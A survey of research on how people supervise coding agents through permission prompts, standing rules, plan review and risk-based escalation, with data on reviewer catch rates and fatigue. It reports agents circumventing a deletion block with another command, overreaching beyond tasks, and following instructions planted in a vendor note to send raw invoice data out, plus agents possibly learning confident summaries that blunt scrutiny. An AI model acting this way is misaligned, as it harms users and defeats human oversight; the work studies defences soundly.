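Reports from real use are not artificial in the way experiments are. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. The reports cover 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause damage. Some agents wiped whole drives, and others leaked passwords. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

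Zhong and colleagues judged that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of these, about three-quarters, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt was too uninformative to judge, and six reports fall into both groups. They attribute users' decisions to turn prompts off to the burden of answering hundreds in a session. If they are right, some of the harm that checkpoints fail to prevent occurs because people found them burdensome and turned them off.

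Such reports are good evidence of how things go wrong. For example, they show that agents get past a block on one deletion command by using another. They can't show how often prompts fail, because people don't report actions they refused. The user noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that indicate when the user learned of it, but the reports probably leave out harm that users haven't noticed, like a leaked password.

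The number of sessions behind the reports is also unknown. Prompts were off in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), close to the quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions that start with permission checks off. This similarity doesn't show that prompts barely reduce harm, because the reports cover 13 products, many describe weaknesses rather than actual sessions, and users may turn prompts off mainly for work they consider safe. Estimating the effect of prompts would require counting harmful and harmless sessions with prompts on and with prompts off, for comparable work.

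### Whether using agents erodes the skill to supervise them

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people will get worse at reviewing agents' actions with practice, because using agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their position paper draws on research on automation, medicine and writing as well as agents.

The argument starts from the demands on an agent's supervisor, who is pursuing their own goal while trying to follow plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. To cope, people take shortcuts. In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper on the written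 accounts agents give of their work, describes the same 17 interviews as showing that developers mostly spot-check. This part of the argument is well supported, and the hidden defects in the Python experiment show what people can miss when they rely on tests.

The next step is that people lose track of what automation is doing when they supervise it and it usually works. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the better a machine handles routine work, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Later experiments found that operators who had been passive were slower to understand a problem and take over. Researchers have studied this step longer than any other, but most of their work concerns machines that do one kind of job, and a coding agent's user may be reading something new at every prompt.

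Mitchell and colleagues argue that the underlying skills fade without use. They cite an observational study of doctors performing colonoscopies, which raised concern that exposure to AI assistance had weakened the doctors' skills, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither task closely resembles approving an agent's commands. Other things may also have changed at the hospitals, and brain connectivity during essay writing is weak evidence of whether someone can spot a bad deletion.

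Finally, Mitchell and colleagues describe the risk of a feedback loop, though they don't document a case of it. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage scrutiny. The evidence is indirect. People tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them, even when this doesn't benefit them.

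None of this evidence directly shows whether people catch fewer of an agent's errors after months of working with one. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues weakly suggests that they might, since better programmers caught more defects, and people who lost programming skill would presumably catch fewer. If using agents had already eroded participants' skills, those who used them more often might have done worse, but they didn't. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed such an effect.

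Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The Python experiment provides some evidence for the objection. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the improvement. People get little of this feedback when they approve actions in ordinary use, because a wrongly approved action may never cause visible trouble.

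A second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They reply that explanations still depend on the reader's judgement and can increase misplaced trust. The confidence ratings in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* are consistent with that, at least for one design.

### A stronger experiment

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor still catches them. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage. The same method could improve on Anthropic's experiment and test whether supervision skills erode.

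Participants would supervise agents on their own projects for several months, after agreeing that some prompts would be fake. The fakes would be rare, appear at random times and do nothing if approved. Each person would see several, so researchers could measure how that person's catch rate changed. Researchers would also record refusals of harmless prompts to calculate the wrongful block rate.

At the end of a study, researchers could show people the commands they had approved and ask what each one would do. People who immediately recognise the danger probably weren't paying attention the first time, while those who still see nothing wrong needed a clearer prompt or more knowledge. Anthropic's 910 misses presumably include both kinds, which need different remedies.

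The study would have to be large but feasible. If a developer answers 100 prompts a day and one in 500 is fake, they see one fake per working week. Two hundred developers would see 1,600 fakes in eight weeks, and at a catch rate of 13.6% they would stop about 218. Adding a group that works without agents for part of each week would help show whether practice preserves the skill. An independent team should run the study and publish the commands afterwards.

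Reviewers who know that some errors are planted may read more carefully than they otherwise would, so the result would probably be an upper estimate of the normal catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that if employers plant errors routinely, the records amount to workplace surveillance. If managers use those records to rate staff, people may become good at spotting planted errors without getting better at spotting real danger.

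## How prompt design and standing rules change the cost

Prompt design and standing rules are two ways to get more protection from each minute of a reviewer's time. A prompt can explain an action better, so that reviewers catch more of the dangerous ones, and a standing rule can decide routine cases in advance, so that reviewers see fewer prompts. In 2026 experiments, fuller prompts reduced unsafe approvals but took longer to read, and rules that people wrote for themselves saved little time and let more overreach through.

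### Four prompts for the same request

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from a simulated agent, making 960 decisions. In one type of scenario, a user asks the agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem shows only in the file's history.

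Each volunteer used one of four prompts:

- the plain prompt gave a short description of the action;
- the exact prompt added the values the tool would receive, such as the file and the recipient;
- the log prompt added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in time order;
- the assembled prompt contained the same facts as the log, but stated their combined consequence (the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor) and linked to the events behind it.

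The assembled prompt didn't say whether the action broke the user's instructions. The reviewer still had to judge that.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Assembled | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

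Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals were 22.5 percentage points lower with the log than with the plain prompt, and fell another 8.3 points when the interface assembled the same facts. After statistical adjustment, the second drop was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so better organisation may not have helped at all. An interval of the same width around the 22.5-point drop would run from about 11 to 34 points, which excludes zero.

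The evidence that organisation saves time is a little stronger. People decided about five seconds faster (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds) with the assembled prompt than with the log. They also answered more comprehension questions correctly (82% against 77%), though that difference could be due to chance. So the assembled prompt is probably the better choice, mainly because it is quicker to read.

The wrongful block rate, the share of harmless requests that people refused, also rose from 8.3% to 14.2% as the prompts became more detailed. People may have become more suspicious in general, but that can't fully explain the change in refusals, because refusals of unsafe requests rose by 31 points and refusals of harmless ones by only six.

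The assembled prompt had no advantage over the log when a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved seven of 30 such requests when they saw the log, and the same number when they saw the assembled prompt. These are small numbers, but one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three files.

The volunteers also always saw correct summaries. In a separate test, the software that produces them flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. A confident summary that leaves out the danger could reassure people, as green ticks may have done for those checking a web agent's answers. The same software can block actions without asking anyone. With one agent, this cut the share of malicious runs that ended in an unsafe action from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104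 to 100 out of 120. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives an automated reviewer a similar report on a command's effects.

### The price of one extra catch

Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which makes the fuller prompts look cheaper than they would be in ordinary use. The assembled prompt takes 16.9 seconds longer than the plain one and raises the catch rate by 30.8 percentage points. If a share $q$ of requests is unsafe, then

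$$\text{extra review time per extra catch}=\frac{16.9\text{ s}}{0.308\,q}\approx\frac{55\text{ s}}{q}.$$

| Unsafe requests | Prompts per extra catch | Extra review time | Extra harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6.5 | 1.8 min | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10 | 32 | 9 min | 1.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 324 | 1.5 hours | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,243 | 15 hours | 189 |

If a reviewer's time is worth \$1 a minute and one in 1,000 requests should be refused, each extra catch with the assembled prompt costs about \$900, plus any losses from 189 mistaken refusals. That is worth paying to stop an agent from wiping a customer database, but far too much to stop it from buying \$12 of travel insurance. When one in 100 requests should be refused, the log needs 2.8 hours of extra review for each extra catch, compared with 1.5 hours for the assembled prompt.

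Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare these prompts. It rose from 68% with the plain prompt to 81% with the assembled one, but only because unsafe requests were so common. If fewer than about 16% of requests were unsafe, the plain prompt would produce more correct decisions, since the assembled prompt's extra mistaken refusals would outnumber the extra unsafe requests it caught. The plain prompt could still be worse, because missing an unsafe request usually does far more harm than refusing a safe one.

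These figures are rough. They are based on median times and on the assumption that people would read just as carefully if danger were rare, which research on habituation makes doubtful. The volunteers were unpaid, made only 12 decisions each and had no work of their own waiting.

The calculation suggests saving the fuller prompt for requests that are more likely to be dangerous. The website agent made 30 requests, two of them dangerous. Showing the fuller prompt every time would add 8.5 minutes of review. If the owner showed it only for five risky requests, and those included both dangerous ones, it would add less than a minute and a half and catch just as many. This depends on the owner sorting the requests correctly, since a dangerous request among the other 25 would get the plain prompt.

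### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Even with better prompts, people still have to make every decision. Standing rules are meant to reduce the number of decisions. Researchers have proposed many ways to write and enforce such rules. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposals with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

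Yan's August 2026 experiment tested whether people without a software background can use rules to protect themselves. One group decided whether to approve each action. In another, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the participants. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Everyone then supervised the same 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task.

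| | Approved every action | Automated reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Intervention time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Most actions the task required went ahead in all three groups. People with rules blocked an adjusted 20 points less than people who had to approve every action (interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with an automated reviewer, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

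The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 (81%) were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Even they saw only 13 prompts instead of 18, because five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically. The average person with rules avoided seven prompts, five because of how Yan had drawn the categories and only two because of their own choices.

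Once a decision came back to them, people with rules usually approved it. Their 35 sessions contained 245 overreach actions:

| What the rule did | Overreach actions | Ran | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Allowed automatically | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Blocked automatically | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Of the 148 overreach actions that ran, people had approved 133 (90%) by hand. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. They were more permissive about all seven actions; for example, 61% let the assistant buy a \$25 airport lounge pass, compared with 32% in the other group.

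Part of that gap is a selection effect, because anyone who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get prompts about it, which left more permissive people answering them. But selection explains only a small part, since counting automatic decisions too, 60% of all overreach ran in the group with rules and 40% in the group without. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the people Yan recruited later to enlarge the group with rules. Without them, the difference in blocking was 25 points, although only 16 people with rules remained. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't test that explanation, but people in all three groups reported similar levels of control.

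A "never" rule in every category would have stopped all seven overreach actions, but also six of the 11 required ones, including the ride to the airport, so people had good reason to avoid it. No required action involved private information, so a "never" rule for that category would have blocked only the two attempts to read it. Still, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" there, which was reasonable because they did not know what would come up that day.

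People also changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, they said what they would want in eight example situations. They were later prompted about 56 overreach actions that resembled examples they had answered with "never", and they approved 24 of them.

This was a poor trade, since people with rules saved an average of 13 seconds overall compared with approving everything, but let through 1.4 more overreach actions each. They spent about 98 seconds answering prompts, which implies that setting up the rules took roughly 31 seconds. If the same averages held over 180 actions with no further setup, they would save about seven minutes and let through 14 more overreach actions. The true time saving could be larger, or there might be none.

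In real use, a system would also have to recognise which actions each rule covers, a problem the experiment avoided by assigning each action to a category beforehand. When Yan had a language model sort 120 real tools, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending the model's least certain cases to the user cut missed stops to 11% but raised unnecessary stops to 7%.

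Yan suggests showing people, before they choose "ask", which actions would trigger approval prompts. Yan also suggests letting them turn repeated approvals into narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person.

### Reusing an approval within limits

Agent products often let people choose "always allow" for a tool connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. This permission covers anything the agent does with the tool, so someone who grants it while the agent searches a folder of sales documents has also allowed it to search their whole home directory. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and these tools and builds narrower rules from individual approvals.

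ConLeash describes each tool call by its source $s$, its destination $d$, the sensitivity of the data $t$ and the set of effects $E$, such as reading, writing or deleting. A new call can run without a prompt if it is no broader than an earlier approval in any of these respects:

$$(s,d,t,E)\sqsubseteq(s',d',t',E')\iff s\sqsubseteq s',\; d\sqsubseteq d',\; t\sqsubseteq t',\; E\subseteq E',$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means "is no broader than" and the primed symbols describe the approval. Suppose a user has allowed the agent to read ordinary files in the sales folder. It can then open another price list there without asking. It has to ask before it deletes that list, emails it to someone, opens a password file in the same folder or searches elsewhere.

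When ConLeash asks for approval, the user can limit it to, for example, this file, this folder or the whole project, and that choice becomes the new rule. Users can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, like "never send files outside this project to other people", which no later approval can override. The program tracks sensitive data as the agent handles it, so it still treats a secret file as unsafe to email after the agent compresses it. A language model classifies each call, and fixed logical rules then determine whether to allow it, block it or ask the user.

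On a benchmark of 984 partly synthetic sequences of tool calls, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that went beyond their limits. But the correct answers came from simulating ConLeash's own procedure, so the result shows that the program applies its rules consistently and is little evidence of whether those rules match what users want.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By their definition, 291 of these calls crossed a limit, and ConLeash detected 278 (95.5%). Claude Code's automated reviewer stopped six, but it is meant to block harmful actions, whether or not the user has approved something similar. In one crossing, an agent deleted a folder in another project, but reading a harmless file there would also have counted. The 278 detections amount to between five and six prompts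 in an average session of 29 calls, and nobody knows how many of them would have prevented harm.

The language model takes 4.69 seconds to classify a call, while the logical check takes 8.2 milliseconds. Over a session of 29 calls, this delays the agent by about two and a quarter minutes but takes none of the user's time. Storing classifications in advance could remove most of the delay.

Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary interface with the choices "allow", "deny" and "always allow". They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary interface. Earlier approvals covered 41.9% of tool calls, so those needed no prompt. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. In a separate set of tasks, ConLeash correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions the participants wrote, failing on vague ones such as "don't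 touch my photos".

These people seem to have been much more willing to commit themselves than those in Yan's experiment, who settled only 19% of their rules in advance. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast makes sense. It is easier to decide how far to trust an agent with a folder when it has just asked to open a file there than to write a rule about private information before the day starts.

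The experiment doesn't show whether ConLeash makes people safer. Li and colleagues give no catch rate for the participants, and a prompt at the limit prevents harm only if the person refuses when they should. A careless "always allow" also lets through every later call inside the limit, not just one as "allow once" does. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may be a sign of fatigue. ConLeash at least makes the user choose each limit, whereas the system in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) is meant to predict people's choices.

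### Approving plans and approving actions

Approving a plan covers many actions at once. Anthropic reports that people reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts, and interprets the gap as a sign that they scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but the rates don't show which kind of review is more accurate.

One reason is that a plan contains many steps, and a person who objects to any of them may reject the whole thing. Suppose someone would refuse 3% of steps, whether they appeared singly or in a plan. The chance that they would object to at least one step in a 16-step plan is

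$$1-0.97^{16}\approx 39\%.$$

The same degree of care could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures. This is only an illustration, because plans vary in length and objections to their steps are unlikely to be independent.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command, because the user may only want a small improvement. In Claude Code, a user who doesn't want to approve a plan can choose "Keep planning", which returns their comments to the agent for another round (*Choose a permission mode*, documentation copy from April 2026). Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that products distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach.

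Developers intervene in an agent's work more often to correct its direction than to stop something dangerous. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervened, the most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way (65%), while 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the agent's direction before it starts, so developers naturally raise that kind of objection when they review one.

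In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what sixteen developers asked for when they reviewed plans. Each developer reviewed one plan in the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and another in Waypoint, an interface that let them comment on particular passages and reject the agent's assumptions. The developers made 137 separate comments and requests. The largest groups were requests for clarification (28), for tests or other evidence (26) and for changes to what the software should do (22). Another 19 concerned only how the plan was presented.

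Waypoint drew out 83 of these comments, compared with 54, but the average time to review and revise a plan rose from 8.2 to 18.0 minutes. Each extra comment took about five and a half extra minutes, including the time the agent spent on revisions. The developers felt more in control and more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did no better on a quiz about the plan. Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans, and every result passed the tests of the task's requirements, as did 16 attempts made without a plan. The tests were too easy to show whether the extra review helped, since one agent passed them despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

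Users can approve plans carelessly too. In interviews before the experiment, six of ten practitioners described skimming plans or limiting the time they spent on them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Some expected to catch any problem in the finished code. Felder and colleagues also cite a deployment of another tool in which engineers approved 82% of plans, so Anthropic's 39% rejection rate may reflect its product as much as plans in general.

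*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) provides the best evidence on what each review catches. In the study, 248 people used an assistant for six everyday tasks, such as banking and travel. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, step in as the assistant carried it out, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the three most revealing tasks ended correctly.

| What was wrong | Neither | Edit the plan | Step in during the work | Both |
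|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plan put two payments in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Nothing, as the plan was already good | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| The plan was good, but the assistant chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Editing the plan helped a little when it was flawed and did harm when it was already good. Stepping in during the work helped when the assistant strayed from a good plan, a mistake nobody could have found by reading the plan. Across all six tasks, no arrangement was reliably better than the others. The assistants were much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date, but a current agent can still do something its plan didn't mention.

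To compare the two reviews fairly, researchers would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some people and in a permission prompt for others, with harmless versions of both. They would then measure how often people catch the dangerous step, how often they wrongly block the harmless one, and how long each review takes. They would also need to include steps that look harmless in the plan and become dangerous only when the agent fills in the details, as when "remove old files" becomes a command that deletes customers' uploads.

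## When an agent should ask: thresholds based on risk and workload

An agent that asks for approval of only some of its actions needs a way to choose which ones. The simplest is to compare the disruption a question would cause with the harm it is likely to prevent.

Suppose an action has a probability $p$ of causing harm worth $L$, the reviewer's catch rate is $c$, and asking costs $k$. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the reviewer stops a share $c$ of harmful actions, so the expected loss falls to $p(1-c)L$, plus the cost of the question. Asking is better when

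$$pcL>k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{k}{cL}.$$

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If a prompt takes 30 seconds and the harm would be equivalent to ten hours of work (36,000 seconds), the threshold for a reviewer who catches 90% of dangerous actions is $30/(0.9\times36{,}000)$, or about 0.09%. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it is 0.61%. The less reliable reviewer should get fewer questions, even though the actions are just as dangerous, because each question prevents less harm. With that reviewer, actions whose risk falls between the two thresholds need some other protection, such as a backup or a sandbox.

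If each prompt also costs the person a minute of getting back to other work, both thresholds triple, to 0.28% and 1.8%.

The same comparison can make skimming reasonable. Suppose careful reading takes 28 seconds longer than a glance and raises the catch rate by 50 percentage points. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the extra care prevents an average of 18 seconds of loss per prompt, less than the 28 seconds it takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people who review an agent's code, and cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious. If the agent asked only about actions with at least a 1% chance of harm, careful reading would prevent at least 180 seconds of loss per prompt and would clearly be worthwhile.

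### Acting, asking and refusing

Asking also costs something when the reviewer refuses a harmless action. Let $b$ be the wrongful block rate and $W$ the cost of each wrongful block. The threshold becomes

$$p>\frac{k+bW}{cL+bW}.$$

If reviewers refuse 3% of harmless actions and the agent's user loses ten minutes to each refusal, the thresholds rise to 0.15% for the 90% reviewer and 0.98% for the 13.6% reviewer.

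The agent could also skip the action without asking anyone. This prevents all the harm but loses ten minutes whenever the action was harmless. Comparing the expected cost of all three options gives these ranges for the probability of harm:

| Reviewer | Act without asking | Ask | Refuse without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% | Below 0.15% | 0.15% to 13% | Above 13% |
| Catches 13.6% | Below 0.98% | 0.98% to 1.7% | Above 1.7% |

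Asking is the best option over a wide range of risks if the reviewer is careful, but hardly ever if the reviewer is careless. When an action has a 5% chance of harm, for example, the agent should ask a careful reviewer, but should not take the action if only a careless one is available.

In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, analysed a similar choice between acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule an appointment. It could stay out of the way, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details. Each option has a value between 0 and 1 that depends on what the user wants. Here are some invented values:

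| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If $g$ is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth $g$ on average, asking is worth $0.7+0.2g$, and doing nothing is worth $0.8-0.4g$. LookOut should do nothing when $g$ is below about 17%, act when it is above about 88%, and ask in between. An unwanted question is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, and lowering its value from 0.7 to 0.6 narrows the range for asking to 29–86%.

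Horvitz also made LookOut's questions less disruptive by timing them. People took longer to want help with long messages, so LookOut waited longer to offer it. Users could adjust the values or set the two thresholds directly.

LookOut asked users about their own wishes, which they presumably knew. The right answer to a permission prompt may depend on what a command will do, which the user may not know. A rule for when agents should ask must therefore account for how often the reviewer catches harmful commands, as well as how disruptive the interruption is.

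The calculation changes again if the agent hands over the whole task. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) considers a junior model that can pass its work to a more reliable senior one. Ignoring the cost of the junior's remaining steps, the junior should hand over when its chance of success is below $q-\gamma/L$, where $q$ is the senior's chance of success, $\gamma$ is the cost of the handover and $L$ is the loss from an error. If the senior succeeds 95% of the time, a handover takes ten minutes and an error loses ten hours, the junior should hand over below about 93%. Handing over to a senior that is no better than the junior doesn't make success more likely, whereas even a mediocre reviewer may catch some of an agent's mistakes.

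### Reversible actions and uncertain estimates

The loss from an action depends heavily on whether anyone can undo it. If an agent might delete ten hours' work, having a backup that takes 15 minutes to restore raises the basic threshold for the 90% reviewer from 0.09% to 3.7%. However, somebody has to notice the deletion while the backup still exists. If one deletion in 20 goes unnoticed until the backup is gone, the average loss is about 44 minutes and the threshold falls to 1.3%.

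*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simpler rule: ask before every irreversible action, and whenever the agent's confidence is too low or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This works well when irreversible actions are rare. But sending an email is irreversible, so an agent sending 200 routine reminders would ask 200 times. If one reminder in 10,000 would do ten hours' worth of harm, each 30-second prompt would prevent less than four seconds of loss on average. The rule is more attractive when nobody can estimate the probability of harm.

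For a single decision, an agent should use the average of its risk estimate, so uncertainty in that estimate is not in itself a reason to ask. If an action's chance of harm is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the agent should treat it as about 0.5%, which is above the 0.09% threshold. The agent should average the possible losses too. If a deletion normally loses one hour but loses 1,000 hours one time in 100, its average loss is about 11 hours, nearly all of it from the rare case.

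The bigger problem is that estimates this small are very hard to check. If a model estimated a 0.09% chance of harm for each of 3,000 actions and none turned out to be harmful, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.1%. A company would need many thousands of carefully labelled actions to tell whether the model's estimates were accurate or several times too low.

The basic rule also treats each action separately, although one mistake can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a conceptual model in which unreviewed errors spread. If all actions were equally risky and errors did not spread, the lowest-cost policy would be to review either everything or nothing. When errors spread, reviewing some actions is worthwhile even if the direct harm from each one is less than the cost of reviewing it. In the model, the optimal share to review is about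 a fifth when direct harm is about a third of the review cost, and 92% when it is 80% of the review cost. These numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that reviewers catch every error.

### Turan's test with 125 actions

Turan (2026) tested how well a model could sort a coding agent's actions with such a threshold in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Turan labelled 125 proposed actions by hand, judging 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. Many were deliberately difficult, including disguised commands and harmless ones that look alarming. A guard program gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the rest. It escalated any action that scored at or above the threshold and let the others run.

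Turan gave each outcome a cost:

| Turan's label | Run automatically | Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

With these penalties, escalating all 125 actions totals 73 points, while running them all totals 1,810. Letting an action run is worthwhile only if the chance that it belongs in the bottom row is below 2%, and the threshold is even lower if the action might belong in the middle row. The guard could rarely put the risk that low, so escalating almost everything gave the lowest total. To avoid missing any dangerous action, it had to escalate nearly all the safe ones too.

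Turan points out that a less extreme cost ratio would allow more automation, but the ratio is not very extreme. If a false alarm wastes 30 seconds, 50 points equal 25 minutes, which is very little for what Turan calls a catastrophe. The mix of actions, two-thirds of which were dangerous, probably matters more. If ten out of 1,000 ordinary actions needed approval and one should be blocked, running everything would incur 100 penalty points and escalating everything would incur 990. Escalating nearly everything makes sense for a stream of hard cases, but it would be a poor default for everyday work.

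Turan also drew a risk–coverage curve to measure how well the guard ranked the actions. Coverage is the share of actions that run automatically, and risk is the share of those that are dangerous. Raising the threshold increases coverage, but it usually increases risk too. The area under the curve summarises this trade-off, and a smaller area is better. It was 0.374 with Haiku and 0.351 with Sonnet, a stronger model. With this mix of labels, we calculate that a random ranking would give about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30. The guard ranked the actions fairly well, but some of those it scored lowest were dangerous, and running even a few of these automatically is enough to do serious harm.

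People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. Turan had a language model label the actions while playing a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. The majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time.

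Three characters played by a model are weak evidence of how much real people disagree, especially since their instructions gave them different attitudes to risk. But real people surely disagree to some extent. Installing an unfamiliar package may be fine on a hobbyist's laptop and unacceptable at a bank, so a single threshold can't suit both, however accurate the risk scores are.

### When reliability falls with workload

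The calculations so far assume that the catch rate stays the same no matter how often the agent asks. Turan also simulated a reviewer who gets tired. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer's catch rate is

$$r(\ell)=\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\,\max(0,\ell-C)\bigr),$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews they can handle before they start to tire. With $C=25$, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, half at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

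Dangerous actions can now get through because the guard lets them run or because a tired reviewer approves them. Escalating more reduces the first problem and worsens the second. Turan varied the guard's threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

| Reviews before tiring | Safest escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through if everything is escalated |
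|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating 64% to 72% of actions was safer than escalating everything. Those percentages are not a guide to how often an agent should ask, because 66% of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous, and a perfect guard would have escalated all of those. If one action in 100 were dangerous, a good guard would escalate far fewer.

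Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to real reviewers, so we can test how much the result depends on it by substituting catch rates measured in people. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a gentler decline, from a study of people reading mammograms, whose detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That is 0.12 percentage points per reading, whereas Turan's tired reviewer loses two points per review.

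The table compares escalating all 125 actions with escalating only the 83 considered dangerous. We assume that dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, that the testers' catch rate drops at the 50th prompt, and that the mammogram decline continues at the same pace. The last column shows how many of those 83 must actually be dangerous for escalating only them to be safer than escalating all 125.

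| Catch rate | Danger let through, 83 escalated | Danger let through, all escalated | Dangerous actions the guard must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, $C=25$ | 37% | 52% | 64 of 83 |
| 17%, then 5% | 88% | 90% | 67 of 83 |
| 78%, falling slowly | 27% | 30% | 81 of 83 |

With the measured rates, escalating less can still be safer, but the gain shrinks from about 15 percentage points to two or three. With a decline as gentle as the mammogram readers', the guard would have to be almost perfect for escalating less to bring any gain. With catch rates like those of Anthropic's testers, nearly nine in ten dangerous actions get through either way, so changing how often the agent asks does little to help.

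These are rough comparisons. People would probably pay more attention if two-thirds of their prompts were dangerous. Escalating less also saves time regardless of fatigue, since 42 fewer prompts at 30 seconds each save 21 minutes.

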